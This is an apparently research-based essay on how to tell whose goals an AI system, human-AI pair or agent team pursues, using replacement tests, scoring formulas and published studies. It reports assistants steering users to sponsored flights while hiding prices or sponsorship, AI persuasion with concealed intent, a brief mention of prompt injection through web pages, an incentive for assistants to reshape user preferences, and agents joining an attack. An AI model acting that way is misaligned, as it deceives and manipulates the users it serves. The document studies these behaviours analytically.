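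Some subgoals are useful for nearly every instruction, so this check doesn't work for them. A robot needs a charged battery both to get the cheese and to move away from it. If it always charges its battery, it scores 0.693 for having a charged battery, however balanced the instructions are. To test whether charging is a goal in itself, the experimenter needs an instruction that makes charging pointless, such as "Stay where you are until your battery runs out." A planner with no goals of its own would let the battery run down.

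A planner without goals of its own can still produce plans that involve gathering resources or avoiding interruptions when these would help with someone else's goal. A user who asks for as much cheese as possible, for example, may get a worrying plan of this kind. Separating the planner from the goal removes one source of danger but makes the wording of the goal more important.

Training could also give a planner goals that nobody intended. Suppose 99% of the instructions in training are "get". A planner that always fetches the cheese then succeeds 99% of the time, so only one trial in a hundred teaches it to follow the instruction. Language models probably see far more requests to finish a task than requests to abandon one, so some of them may learn to finish tasks whether or not the user still wants them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model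 can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

### How obedient companies want their models to be

OpenAI says it aims to build something fairly close to an instructable planner. The company wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It argues that if models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. For example, a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking her to justify it.

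The model should still refuse to serve some goals. Hard rules forbid it to help anyone make a bomb, for example. It also has defaults for whatever an instruction leaves open, which is usually a lot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, each goal is a logical formula that specifies exactly what counts as success. Ordinary requests are less exact, so the planner has to supply part of the goal itself. Greater intelligence doesn't fully solve this because, as OpenAI points out, it doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make.

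The chain of command also determines whose words count as instructions. The cheese planner receives which side the cheese is on and the user's instruction as separate inputs, but a language model receives both facts and instructions as text. OpenAI warns that a model might follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. It should treat those instructions as facts about the page. If it follows them, it takes its goal from the stranger who wrote the page instead of from the user.

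Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts more emphasis on values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values the company wants Claude to have, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. According to Lawfare, these values override any other instructions or policies from Anthropic or a user. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. If this training works, replacing the user will change much, but not all, of what Claude pursues.

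The contrast is one of degree. OpenAI's hard rules also stay in place when the user changes, and OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad dispositions, such as avoiding bad surprises and keeping track of what the user intends.

These documents describe what the companies want, and there is limited published evidence of how well the models comply. OpenAI tested successive models on a small set of examples covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and reported that newer models complied better. It believes that most of the improvement is real and that a small part comes from judging older models by newer policies. But a model with its own goal would also comply whenever obedience served that goal, so a test for such goals would have to include instructions that conflict with them.

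## Whose goals a human-AI team pursues when the AI plans

A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and lets the car decide which lanes to use, where to turn and when to brake. Chai and Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that the taxi would be useless to her if she had to specify all of that in advance.

People often care about things they don't mention. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of assistants with simulated users, includes a traveller who wanted to fly with American Airlines and use a lounge. Before the traveller had stated any preference, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded a Southwest flight via Houston as its choice, and nothing the traveller said later could change the record. GPT-5.5 recorded a flight in 19 of 67 first replies. Eleven of those flights were wrong, five were correct but not the best, and three were the best.

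This traveller could at least see the mistake, but a user may never notice if an assistant does what she asked while also following a preference that did not come from her.

### Two cheap flights

Suppose an assistant can book one of four flights, a cheap one and an expensive one on each of airlines A and B. The user always asks for a cheap flight and says nothing about the airline. The assistant always books the cheap flight on A.

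If the target is price alone, the maximum-entropy policy that always books a cheap flight gives each of the two cheap flights a probability of 1/2, while random choice gives every flight 1/4. The assistant's MEG score is then ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the target is price and airline together, the best-fitting policy books the cheap flight on A with probability 1, and the score is ln 1 − ln(1/4) = ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

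The request accounts for 0.693 nats, and the other 0.693 comes from the preference for A that the assistant added. A weaker preference would add less.

| What the assistant books | Score for price | Score for price and airline | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap flight on A, always | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| The cheap flight on A 80% of the time, otherwise the cheap one on B | 0.693 | 0.886 | 0.193 |
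| Either cheap flight, at random | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The subtraction works only because both airlines sell a flight at each price. If A had the only cheap flight, the request would already determine the airline, and the two scores would be equal. The analyst also needs a long enough record. After one booking, an assistant that picks between the cheap flights at random seems to favor one airline as consistently as an assistant that always picks A. Over ten bookings, the random assistant would choose the same airline every time in only one of 512 cases.

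### Replacing the user, the AI and the instructions

The replacement test can help find where the preference for A comes from, which the scores don't show. The experimenter brings in a new user who wants an expensive, flexible ticket. If the assistant now books the expensive flight on A, replacing the user has removed the preference for cheap flights but not the preference for A. The experimenter can also bring in a user who asks for a cheap flight on B. If the assistant books it, it was using A only as a default, but if it still books A, it is overriding the user.

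The experimenter should then bring back the original user and replace the AI, because the two replacements together have four possible results.

| | A remains with a new AI | A disappears with a new AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A remains with a new user** | Both favour A, or something else does | The AI favours A |
| **A disappears with a new user** | The user favours A | The preference depends on both of them |

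The "something else" may be in the scaffold, which often contains instructions from the company that runs the assistant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested the effect of such instructions on 23 language models. Each model worked as a flight-booking assistant, with instructions suggesting that it favour airlines that paid the company a commission. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so any bias a model had toward a particular airline would average out.

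Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows the average rates for five models and the signed MEG scores those rates imply for choosing the cheap flight.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Signed score for the cheap flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | −0.237 |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | −0.082 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0.034 |
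| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0.100 |

An assistant that served only the user would have scored 0.693, so a score of 0 is not neutral. All five models date from 2025, and current models may have different rates.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% of the time on average) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%), though neither group had asked for it. The rates alone don't show why. The models may have inferred that richer users care less about price, which would be a guess about the users' goals, or they may have judged that richer users could afford to serve the company's goals.

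*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token user prompt stopped sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Pursuing the sponsor's goal therefore seems to have been a default in those models, which users could switch off if they thought to ask.

### Habits, constraints and ulterior motives

If the experimenter finds that the preference for A comes from the AI, that preference could still reflect a habit, a constraint or an ulterior motive. An assistant with a *habit* follows a fixed rule whatever its effects, such as taking the first cheap flight on an alphabetical list. A *constraint* rules out some options. If airline B has lost its licence, an assistant that never suggests breaking the law will always book A. An *ulterior motive* is a further goal that distorts the plans, such as earning commission from A.

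All three produce the same bookings and the same score of 1.386, but they respond differently to changes.

| What the experimenter changes | Takes the first cheap flight listed | Avoids unlicensed airlines | Seeks commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reverses the list | Switches to B | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| She restores B's licence | Stays with A | Has no preference | Stays with A |
| She moves the commission to B | Stays with A | Stays with A | Switches to B |

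An assistant with an ulterior motive may also find new ways to pursue it. If the user leans towards B, an assistant that seeks commission has a reason to omit B's lower price or mention its delays. A constraint gives it no such reason. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law isn't necessarily trying to reduce crime, and when all the options are legal, she gives the same advice as anyone else. A constraint can still cost the user money if the only licensed flight is expensive, but it is much less likely than a motive to lead to schemes for gaining influence.

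In Wu and colleagues' study, the models rarely lied about facts, but some concealed prices when the comparison was unfavourable to the sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. Models that wanted the commission might behave this way, but the behaviour isn't enough to show that these models did. They were instructed to favour the sponsor and may simply have followed that instruction in several ways.

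Sales records are even less informative. Travel platforms test an assistant's messages by checking whether customers book. But *TourMart* (2026) points out that steering a traveller towards a worse match with a higher commission can have the same effect on bookings as finding her a better match. Telling the two apart would require measuring how well the trip suited her.

The motive may also belong to the developer rather than the model. Suppose a developer profits from longer chats and trains its model on feedback that rewards them. The model may learn only a habit of asking one more question, which it would keep even if the developer started losing money on long chats. The developer would then retrain it, so the two together would respond to the change as a system with a motive does. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest whether or not any user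 is harmed. Correcting one bad habit doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has an interest in keeping users engaged when it makes its next decision.

Developers say they want to avoid this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes similar statements from several developers, but reports that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. This comparison is a replacement test that changes the subject of the question instead of the user.

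### An assistant that is unsure what the user wants

An assistant could avoid adding preferences of its own by treating the user's goal as something to find out. *Assistance games* formalize this idea: the AI shares the user's utility function, but only she knows what it is. The AI assigns a probability to each function she might have, updates these probabilities as she speaks and acts, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

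Suppose the user has a favourite airline but hasn't said which. A cheap flight on her favourite is worth 10 to her, a cheap flight on the other is worth 6, and answering a question costs her 1. If the AI thinks A is her favourite with probability p, booking A without asking is worth

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Booking A straight away is therefore better only if p is above 3/4. By symmetry, booking B straight away is better only if p is below 1/4. In between, the AI asks. It needs no separate rule telling it to consult her, because its uncertainty is reason enough.

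The AI will stop asking once it is confident, so it matters how it interprets the evidence. Suppose p starts at 1/2, and the user picks her favourite airline 80% of the time when she chooses for herself. If she then books A, p rises to 0.8 and the AI no longer needs to ask. But she may have booked A only because the AI suggested it. If she accepts that suggestion 95% of the time when A is her favourite and 75% of the time when it isn't, p should rise only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.75), or about 0.56, and the AI should still ask. An AI that treats accepted suggestions as choices she made on her own could book A for years and count every booking as more evidence that she prefers it.

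The designer of an assistance game chooses in advance whose utility function sets the payoff, so the game doesn't determine whose goal should count. Here the payoff is the user's utility, so the interests of the airline, the company and the other passengers matter only if she cares about them. If the designer used the company's utility function instead, the AI would use the same reasoning to work out how much commission the company wants. If the payoff combined several people's utilities, the designer would have to choose their weights, since Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply any.

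The simplest versions also assume that the user's utility function is fixed. Suppose the AI can persuade her to stop caring about the airline without lowering its payoff. Either cheap flight is then worth 10 to her, so the AI gets 10 instead of the 9 it would get by asking. An AI whose payoff depends on what she wants afterwards therefore gains by making her easier to please. Basing the payoff on what she wanted at the start removes this incentive, but then the AI would disregard any good reasons she had for changing her mind.

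### When the AI changes what the user wants

The replacement test can also mislead when the user's wishes change. Suppose the assistant books airline A for a year, and the user collects so many of A's frequent-flyer points that she starts asking for A by name. The company then removes the preference for A from the assistant's instructions. New users now get whichever airline they ask for, while the old user would get A from any assistant. An experimenter who ran the test then would conclude that the preference came from the user, although she now has it because of the assistant's earlier bookings.

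To find out whether the AI shaped a user's wishes, an experimenter would have to replace the AI before those wishes formed and see what the user came to want instead. Nobody can observe the same person under both conditions, but randomised experiments can compare groups.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to receive. They secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the participants who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to an AI instructed to promote those books. If the promotion put nobody off sponsored books, the AI was responsible for nearly two-thirds of the sponsored choices in its group, although we can't tell which ones.

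Warning participants and labelling the sponsored books lowered the figure only to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. When the AI was told to hide its intent, the figure was 40.7%, and participants were much worse at identifying the promoted books.

Many of these choices probably reflected weak preferences, because most participants in every group gave up their book when the researchers offered a dollar instead. But participants who had talked to the promoting AI kept their books about as often as the others did. When they learned about the sponsorship, the proportion who kept their books fell by only about five percentage points.

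*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on political opinions and donations, with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues, had done paid research and could win £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

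In the donation experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. That was more than three times the increase from talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI seems to have succeeded mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when limited to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so users can't rely on their own judgement to avoid changing their minds for bad reasons.

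Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore leaves most people's aims roughly where they were. An assistant that someone consults every day has many more opportunities to change their aims, but the experiments didn't test this. In both studies the AI was also instructed to persuade, so the results show how much it can influence people, not how much it does when someone simply asks for help.

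People don't automatically do what an AI recommends, either. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 participants chose pension investments. The distance between a participant's final portfolio and the recommended one depended mostly on the distance at the start, and no experimental treatment detectably changed how closely people followed the recommendation. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes earlier research in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but rarely adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

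In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. On this definition, relying on an AI isn't disempowering in itself. For example, a user isn't disempowered by letting it book a flight she is happy with.

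The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Milder problems were more frequent in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment. In 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270, there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

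These figures are rough. People who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation, so the true rate of regretted actions is probably higher. A language model did the classifying, and it came within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers also had to guess each user's values from a single conversation.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than usual. This is a problem for assistance games that rely on such ratings, because an AI that treats a thumbs-up as evidence that it understood the user's goals could learn to make more of the user's decisions for them.

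The user and the assistant can also influence each other. Suppose the user learns that "the usual" gets her a cheap flight with a good seat, and the assistant learns that she accepts A when she says it. A new user doesn't know the phrase, and a new assistant doesn't know what it means, so the preference for A disappears whichever one the experimenter replaces. The experimenter therefore can't attribute the preference to either of them alone. If the new assistant can read the old bookings, it may learn the phrase within a few days, so the result will depend on how long the experimenter waits. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes closely connected humans and AI systems as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies", which seems about right for this pair.

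### Shared intentions, tools and mandates

We might say that the user and the assistant jointly intend to book a cheap flight. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney discuss the philosopher Ben Laurence's account of shared intention. In a ship's crew, for example, the captain knows without having to observe anyone that the crew is heading for harbour. The sailors may not know the whole plan, but they can defer to someone who does, and each can explain his own actions by what the crew is doing together.

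The flight booking fits part of this description. The user knows what the pair is trying to do, and that purpose explains why the assistant chose a cheap flight, but not why it chose A. So if the pair has a shared intention, it is to book a cheap flight, and the preference for A isn't part of it.

Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI can share an intention. They adopt the philosopher Sebastian Rödl's view that partners who share an intention must each be conscious of the other's understanding of what they are doing together. They argue that because an AI isn't conscious, the user can't defer to it when someone asks why she is flying with A, and that relying on it weakens her understanding of her own actions.

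This argument depends on the premise that no AI is conscious, which they assert but don't prove. Even without that premise, an assistant's explanation might not be its real reason. If the assistant says it chose airline A because A is punctual, the experimenter can make airline B more punctual than A and see whether the choice changes. An assistant that passed this check wouldn't satisfy Rödl, but it would give the user a reason she could rely on.

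The view that only the user has a goal, and the AI is a tool like a pencil, works well when the AI adds nothing. If it picks between the cheap flights at random, everything predictable about the booking comes from her request. But this view leaves out the preference for A, which she never had. If that preference is only a habit, it could fairly be called a defect in the tool, as with a pencil that always drifts to the left. That description fits much less well if the assistant finds new ways to sell A whenever she resists.

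The remaining view is that acting for someone else is a distinct kind of agency. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent *delegated* if it has a mandate, meaning that someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that authorisation. An agent without a mandate is *autonomous*, even if its goals originally came from outside. A *symbiotic* agent is a delegated agent that has a standing mandate and keeps track of the person's situation, such as a personal assistant that decides for itself when to interrupt them. The account is purely theoretical, and its author works for an AI company, but it helps separate where a goal came from and who authorised it.

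The replacement test concerns only where a goal came from. Suppose one user tells the assistant to book any cheap flight it likes, and another tells it to choose between equally cheap flights without favouring any airline. It books A for both users every time, and both cases get the same score and the same results in a replacement test. Only the second user has reason to complain, because the first authorised the assistant to choose as it liked.

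Mandates can be harder to trace when one AI delegates to another. The user might ask her assistant for a cheap flight, and the assistant might pass the search to an airline's booking agent. In Dias Ferreira's terms, the assistant is the *delegator*, who assigns the task, while the user may still be the *principal*, on whose behalf it is done. But the booking agent may also have a mandate from the airline to sell the airline's own flights. If it leaves out a cheaper flight on airline B, it may be fulfilling the airline's mandate but not the user's.

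## Experiments on model teams, scaffolds and human-AI pairs

Experiments on composite AI systems rarely test whether a system has a goal, or whose goal it is. Most measure *performance* (how often the system succeeds) or *consistency* (how little its behaviour varies between attempts). Neither is the same as goal-directedness. The planner on the icy floor often slipped away from the cheese but was no less directed at it, and the broken thermostat that always heats is perfectly consistent but not goal-directed. These experiments can still show whether a whole does better or worse than its parts would suggest.

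### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, give this formula for their measure of goal-directedness, which adjusts for ability:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average performance on a task, R₀ is the average for random choices, and R_c is the average the model would reach if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

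Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Random choices average 16 cm. One model could average 17.8 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure the blocks, but it averages only 17.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.67. A less capable model that can average at most 17 cm, and achieves that, scores 1 although its towers are shorter. MacDermott and colleagues' score would reverse this ranking because it depends only on the heights the models achieve.

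The experiments used a similar task with three to five blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 and 10 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to 7%, and averaging ten reduces it to 1%.

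To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors drawn from these to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The subtasks were to think of possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. A third task also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's own. The last task combined all of these with the noisy measurements.

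Most of the eight models did worse on the larger tasks than their separate abilities predicted, often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could have achieved.

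Worse performance in longer conversations doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

Another explanation, which would expose a weakness in the measure, is that the models had other goals. Developers may have trained them to be brief or to finish promptly, and a model pursuing both height and speed would stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. They queried the models in March and April 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

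The parts in this experiment are one model's abilities rather than separate components, but the lesson also applies to components. Someone who tests a model's height estimation in isolation will overestimate how well a composite that relies on that model will measure blocks. The same formula could score a whole team if R_c were calculated from its members' separate abilities.

The ability-adjusted score is undefined for a component that can't affect the result. If nine other reviewers always approve a fix, the tenth achieves the same result with its own votes, random votes or the best policy available to it, so its score is 0/0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for ability might deal with the case of a stone said to crave cheese, but the formula gives 0/0 for the stone too.

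A component can also fall short because something in its surroundings distracts it. Arghal and colleagues built mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. Their model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key. The difference of about four percentage points could be chance, but the preference for the key looks real. A measure of route efficiency would not detect this preference, because both routes are equally short.

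### One model in two scaffolds

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports results for one model with two different scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, meaning the text available to it.

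This is close to a replacement test in which the experimenter replaces the scaffold and keeps the model. Competence changed a great deal, which means that much of it belonged to the model and scaffold together. The two scores are no evidence that the goal changed, because a model that loses track of what it has learned will do badly even at a task it is still pursuing.

The result also shows how much the capability-adjusted score depends on the system boundary. Suppose random play scores about 0 and we take 99.9% as the best the model can do. Its goal-directedness with the standard scaffold is then 62.7/99.9, or 0.63. But if we count the scaffold's limits as part of the system, 62.7% may be the best the system can do, which would make its goal-directedness 1. The lower figure suggests that the model was only weakly directed at the goal, when it may have fallen short only because it lost track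 of earlier information.

There is no result for the model without a scaffold, because some program has to pass the model's moves to the environment and return the environment's responses. Everitt and colleagues describe their models as unscaffolded, but they also needed a simple loop of this kind. Any score on an interactive task therefore measures a composite of the model and the program that connects it to the environment.

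### When adding models helps

A further problem in comparing teams with single models is that teams usually get more computing time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single models the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a model working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation.

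The experiments used four types of team. In an independent team, members worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, members debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its members could also message one another.

The table gives average success rates, with changes relative to the single model.

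| Task | Single model | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised (−19%) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent (−15%) |
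| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent (−70%) |

The average change was −0.3%, but individual results included large gains and losses. A financial question often divides into parts that several models can research at once, such as a company's filings, its operations and the news. Crafting a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. A single model looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one member researched the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. Messages between members used up steps that a single model would have spent on the task.

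Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single model succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is at best a tendency, since a single model scored 62.9% on the office work and the decentralised team still improved on it. They also fit an equation that predicts success from 20 terms, including measures of how well the members coordinate. The full equation explains 37.3% of the variation in held-out cases, but a version with only the model's intelligence, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%. They report that the full equation also has the best AIC, a score that penalises extra terms, but in their table every simpler version has a better AIC. The evidence that organisation matters comes mainly from the large differences between tasks, and the equation adds little.

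Independent teams are often said to "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, rather than of how often tasks fail. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single model.

Converting these success rates into MEG scores would give the team and the single model different upper bounds, because a team makes many decisions that a single model doesn't, including every message between members. The capability-adjusted formula is easier to apply. If random actions score about 0 and a single model's result represents what the members can do, the independent Minecraft team scores 17.0/56.8, or 0.30, and the centralised finance team scores 63.1/34.9, or 1.81.

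The finance team's score of 1.81 means that a single model's result understates what several models can do in the same number of steps, not that the team tried almost twice as hard as it could. The Minecraft team's score of 0.30 doesn't establish that the team lost its goal, because it may have pursued the wall throughout and wasted its steps on messages. An experimenter could test this by giving the team unlimited steps and seeing whether it then crafts the wall.

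In other comparisons, teams often added little. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text each agent processed when teams developed applications. The amount was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, which makes eight an economical team size for those tasks, though not necessarily a successful one.

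### How teams fail

Success rates don't show why a team failed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of teams at work. The researchers closely analysed 150 records to build a list of 14 kinds of failure, then used it to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks for building teams. The kinds fall into three groups:

- Design failures, such as a model that ignores its assigned role or a team with no rule for when to stop.
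- Failures between agents, such as restarting a conversation, drifting off the task or ignoring what another agent wrote.
- Failures of checking, where nobody verifies the result or someone verifies it wrongly.

An experimenter could find some of these failures by testing each model alone, since a model that ignores its role in a team will probably also ignore it when working alone. Other failures, such as ignoring other models, can only appear when models are tested together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes interactions that make existing failures more or less common from those that create new ones.

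According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation. That is plausible, but a list of failures doesn't establish it. The records came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a newer model might read other agents' messages more carefully. Counting a team's failures also doesn't show that a single model would have avoided them.

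Most of these failures look like incompetence, so a team can suffer from them even when every member pursues the shared task. *Risk Analysis Techniques* also describes agents that "fail competently", pursuing their own goals well in ways that together cause trouble. The evaluation organisation METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The members of that collective were already agents individually.

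A team may also have no single task to judge it by. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and serve different principals, and compares how they fail with the 14 kinds of failure. Some of their failures match none of the 14, because they can arise only when agents have separate principals, private information or separate physical workspaces. Others are failures for one principal but not for another. For example, when the airline's booking agent leaves out a cheaper flight, it fails the customer but not the airline. A single success rate would have to define success from one principal's point of view.

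### Ten models guessing a number

Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests more directly whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number, and the total has to equal a hidden target. Each copy is told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many others there are.

The game is hard for models that all reason alike. Suppose the target is 230 and ten models each guess 25, for a total of 250. Told that this is too high, they all go down by 5, and the total falls to 200. Then they all go back up by 5, and the total is 250 again. They would have hit the target if only four of them had gone down. A single program in charge of all ten guesses could avoid this problem by searching for the total directly. In preliminary trials with 3 to 15 models, each extra model lowered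 the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp comes on when two coin flips match. An observer must see both coins to learn anything about the lamp, and seeing both is enough to know whether it is on, so the pair provides 0.693 nats of synergy. Synergy is a property of the whole that the parts lack, but it has nothing to do with goals, since neither the coins nor the lamp has any.

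The experiment compared three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. One set contained only the rules. Another gave each model a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality. The third gave personas and also told the models to think about what the others might do.

The groups showed signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions. These signs were faint in individual groups, since on one test only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, as were several corrected versions. Only the third set of instructions made the guesses of three models informative about the group's next error. Looking at three models instead of the best pair added nothing, so the models seem to have coordinated in pairs.

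Riedl interprets the third set of instructions as turning a collection of models into an integrated, goal-directed unit. The evidence for "goal-directed" is weaker than the evidence for "integrated". A group that alternated forever between 200 and 250 would also have highly predictable errors, but would never reach 230. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Synergy alone didn't predict success, although it did in groups whose members also provided a lot of overlapping information. The third set of instructions may have improved success by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of significance.

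A better test of the group's goal would change the target halfway through a game without telling the models. A goal-directed group should move towards the new target, while an oscillating group would reach it only by luck. The experimenter would also need to score each model while it plays in the group, to see whether the goal belongs to the group rather than its members. Every model had already been told that the total had to match the target, so any goal the group has didn't emerge from parts that lacked it.

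### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Studies of consistency test whether a system fails in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes between attempts. They call the proportion due to variance the model's *incoherence*.

For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0. One that answers 90 and 110 equally often has an incoherence of 1, because its average is right, so all its error is variance. If a model answers 100 and 120 equally often, its average is 10 too high, which contributes 10² = 100 to the squared error. The variation around that average contributes another 100, so half the error is variance and the incoherence is 0.5.

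The longer models spent reasoning or acting in these experiments, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. A common worry about advanced AI is that it will competently pursue the wrong goal. A system doing that should fail in the same direction each time, so scattered failures on long tasks are some evidence that those failures have a different cause.

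The coherence of a system's errors doesn't show whether it has a goal. A novice chess player wants to win every game but loses each in a different way, while a habit can produce the same error each time without a goal.

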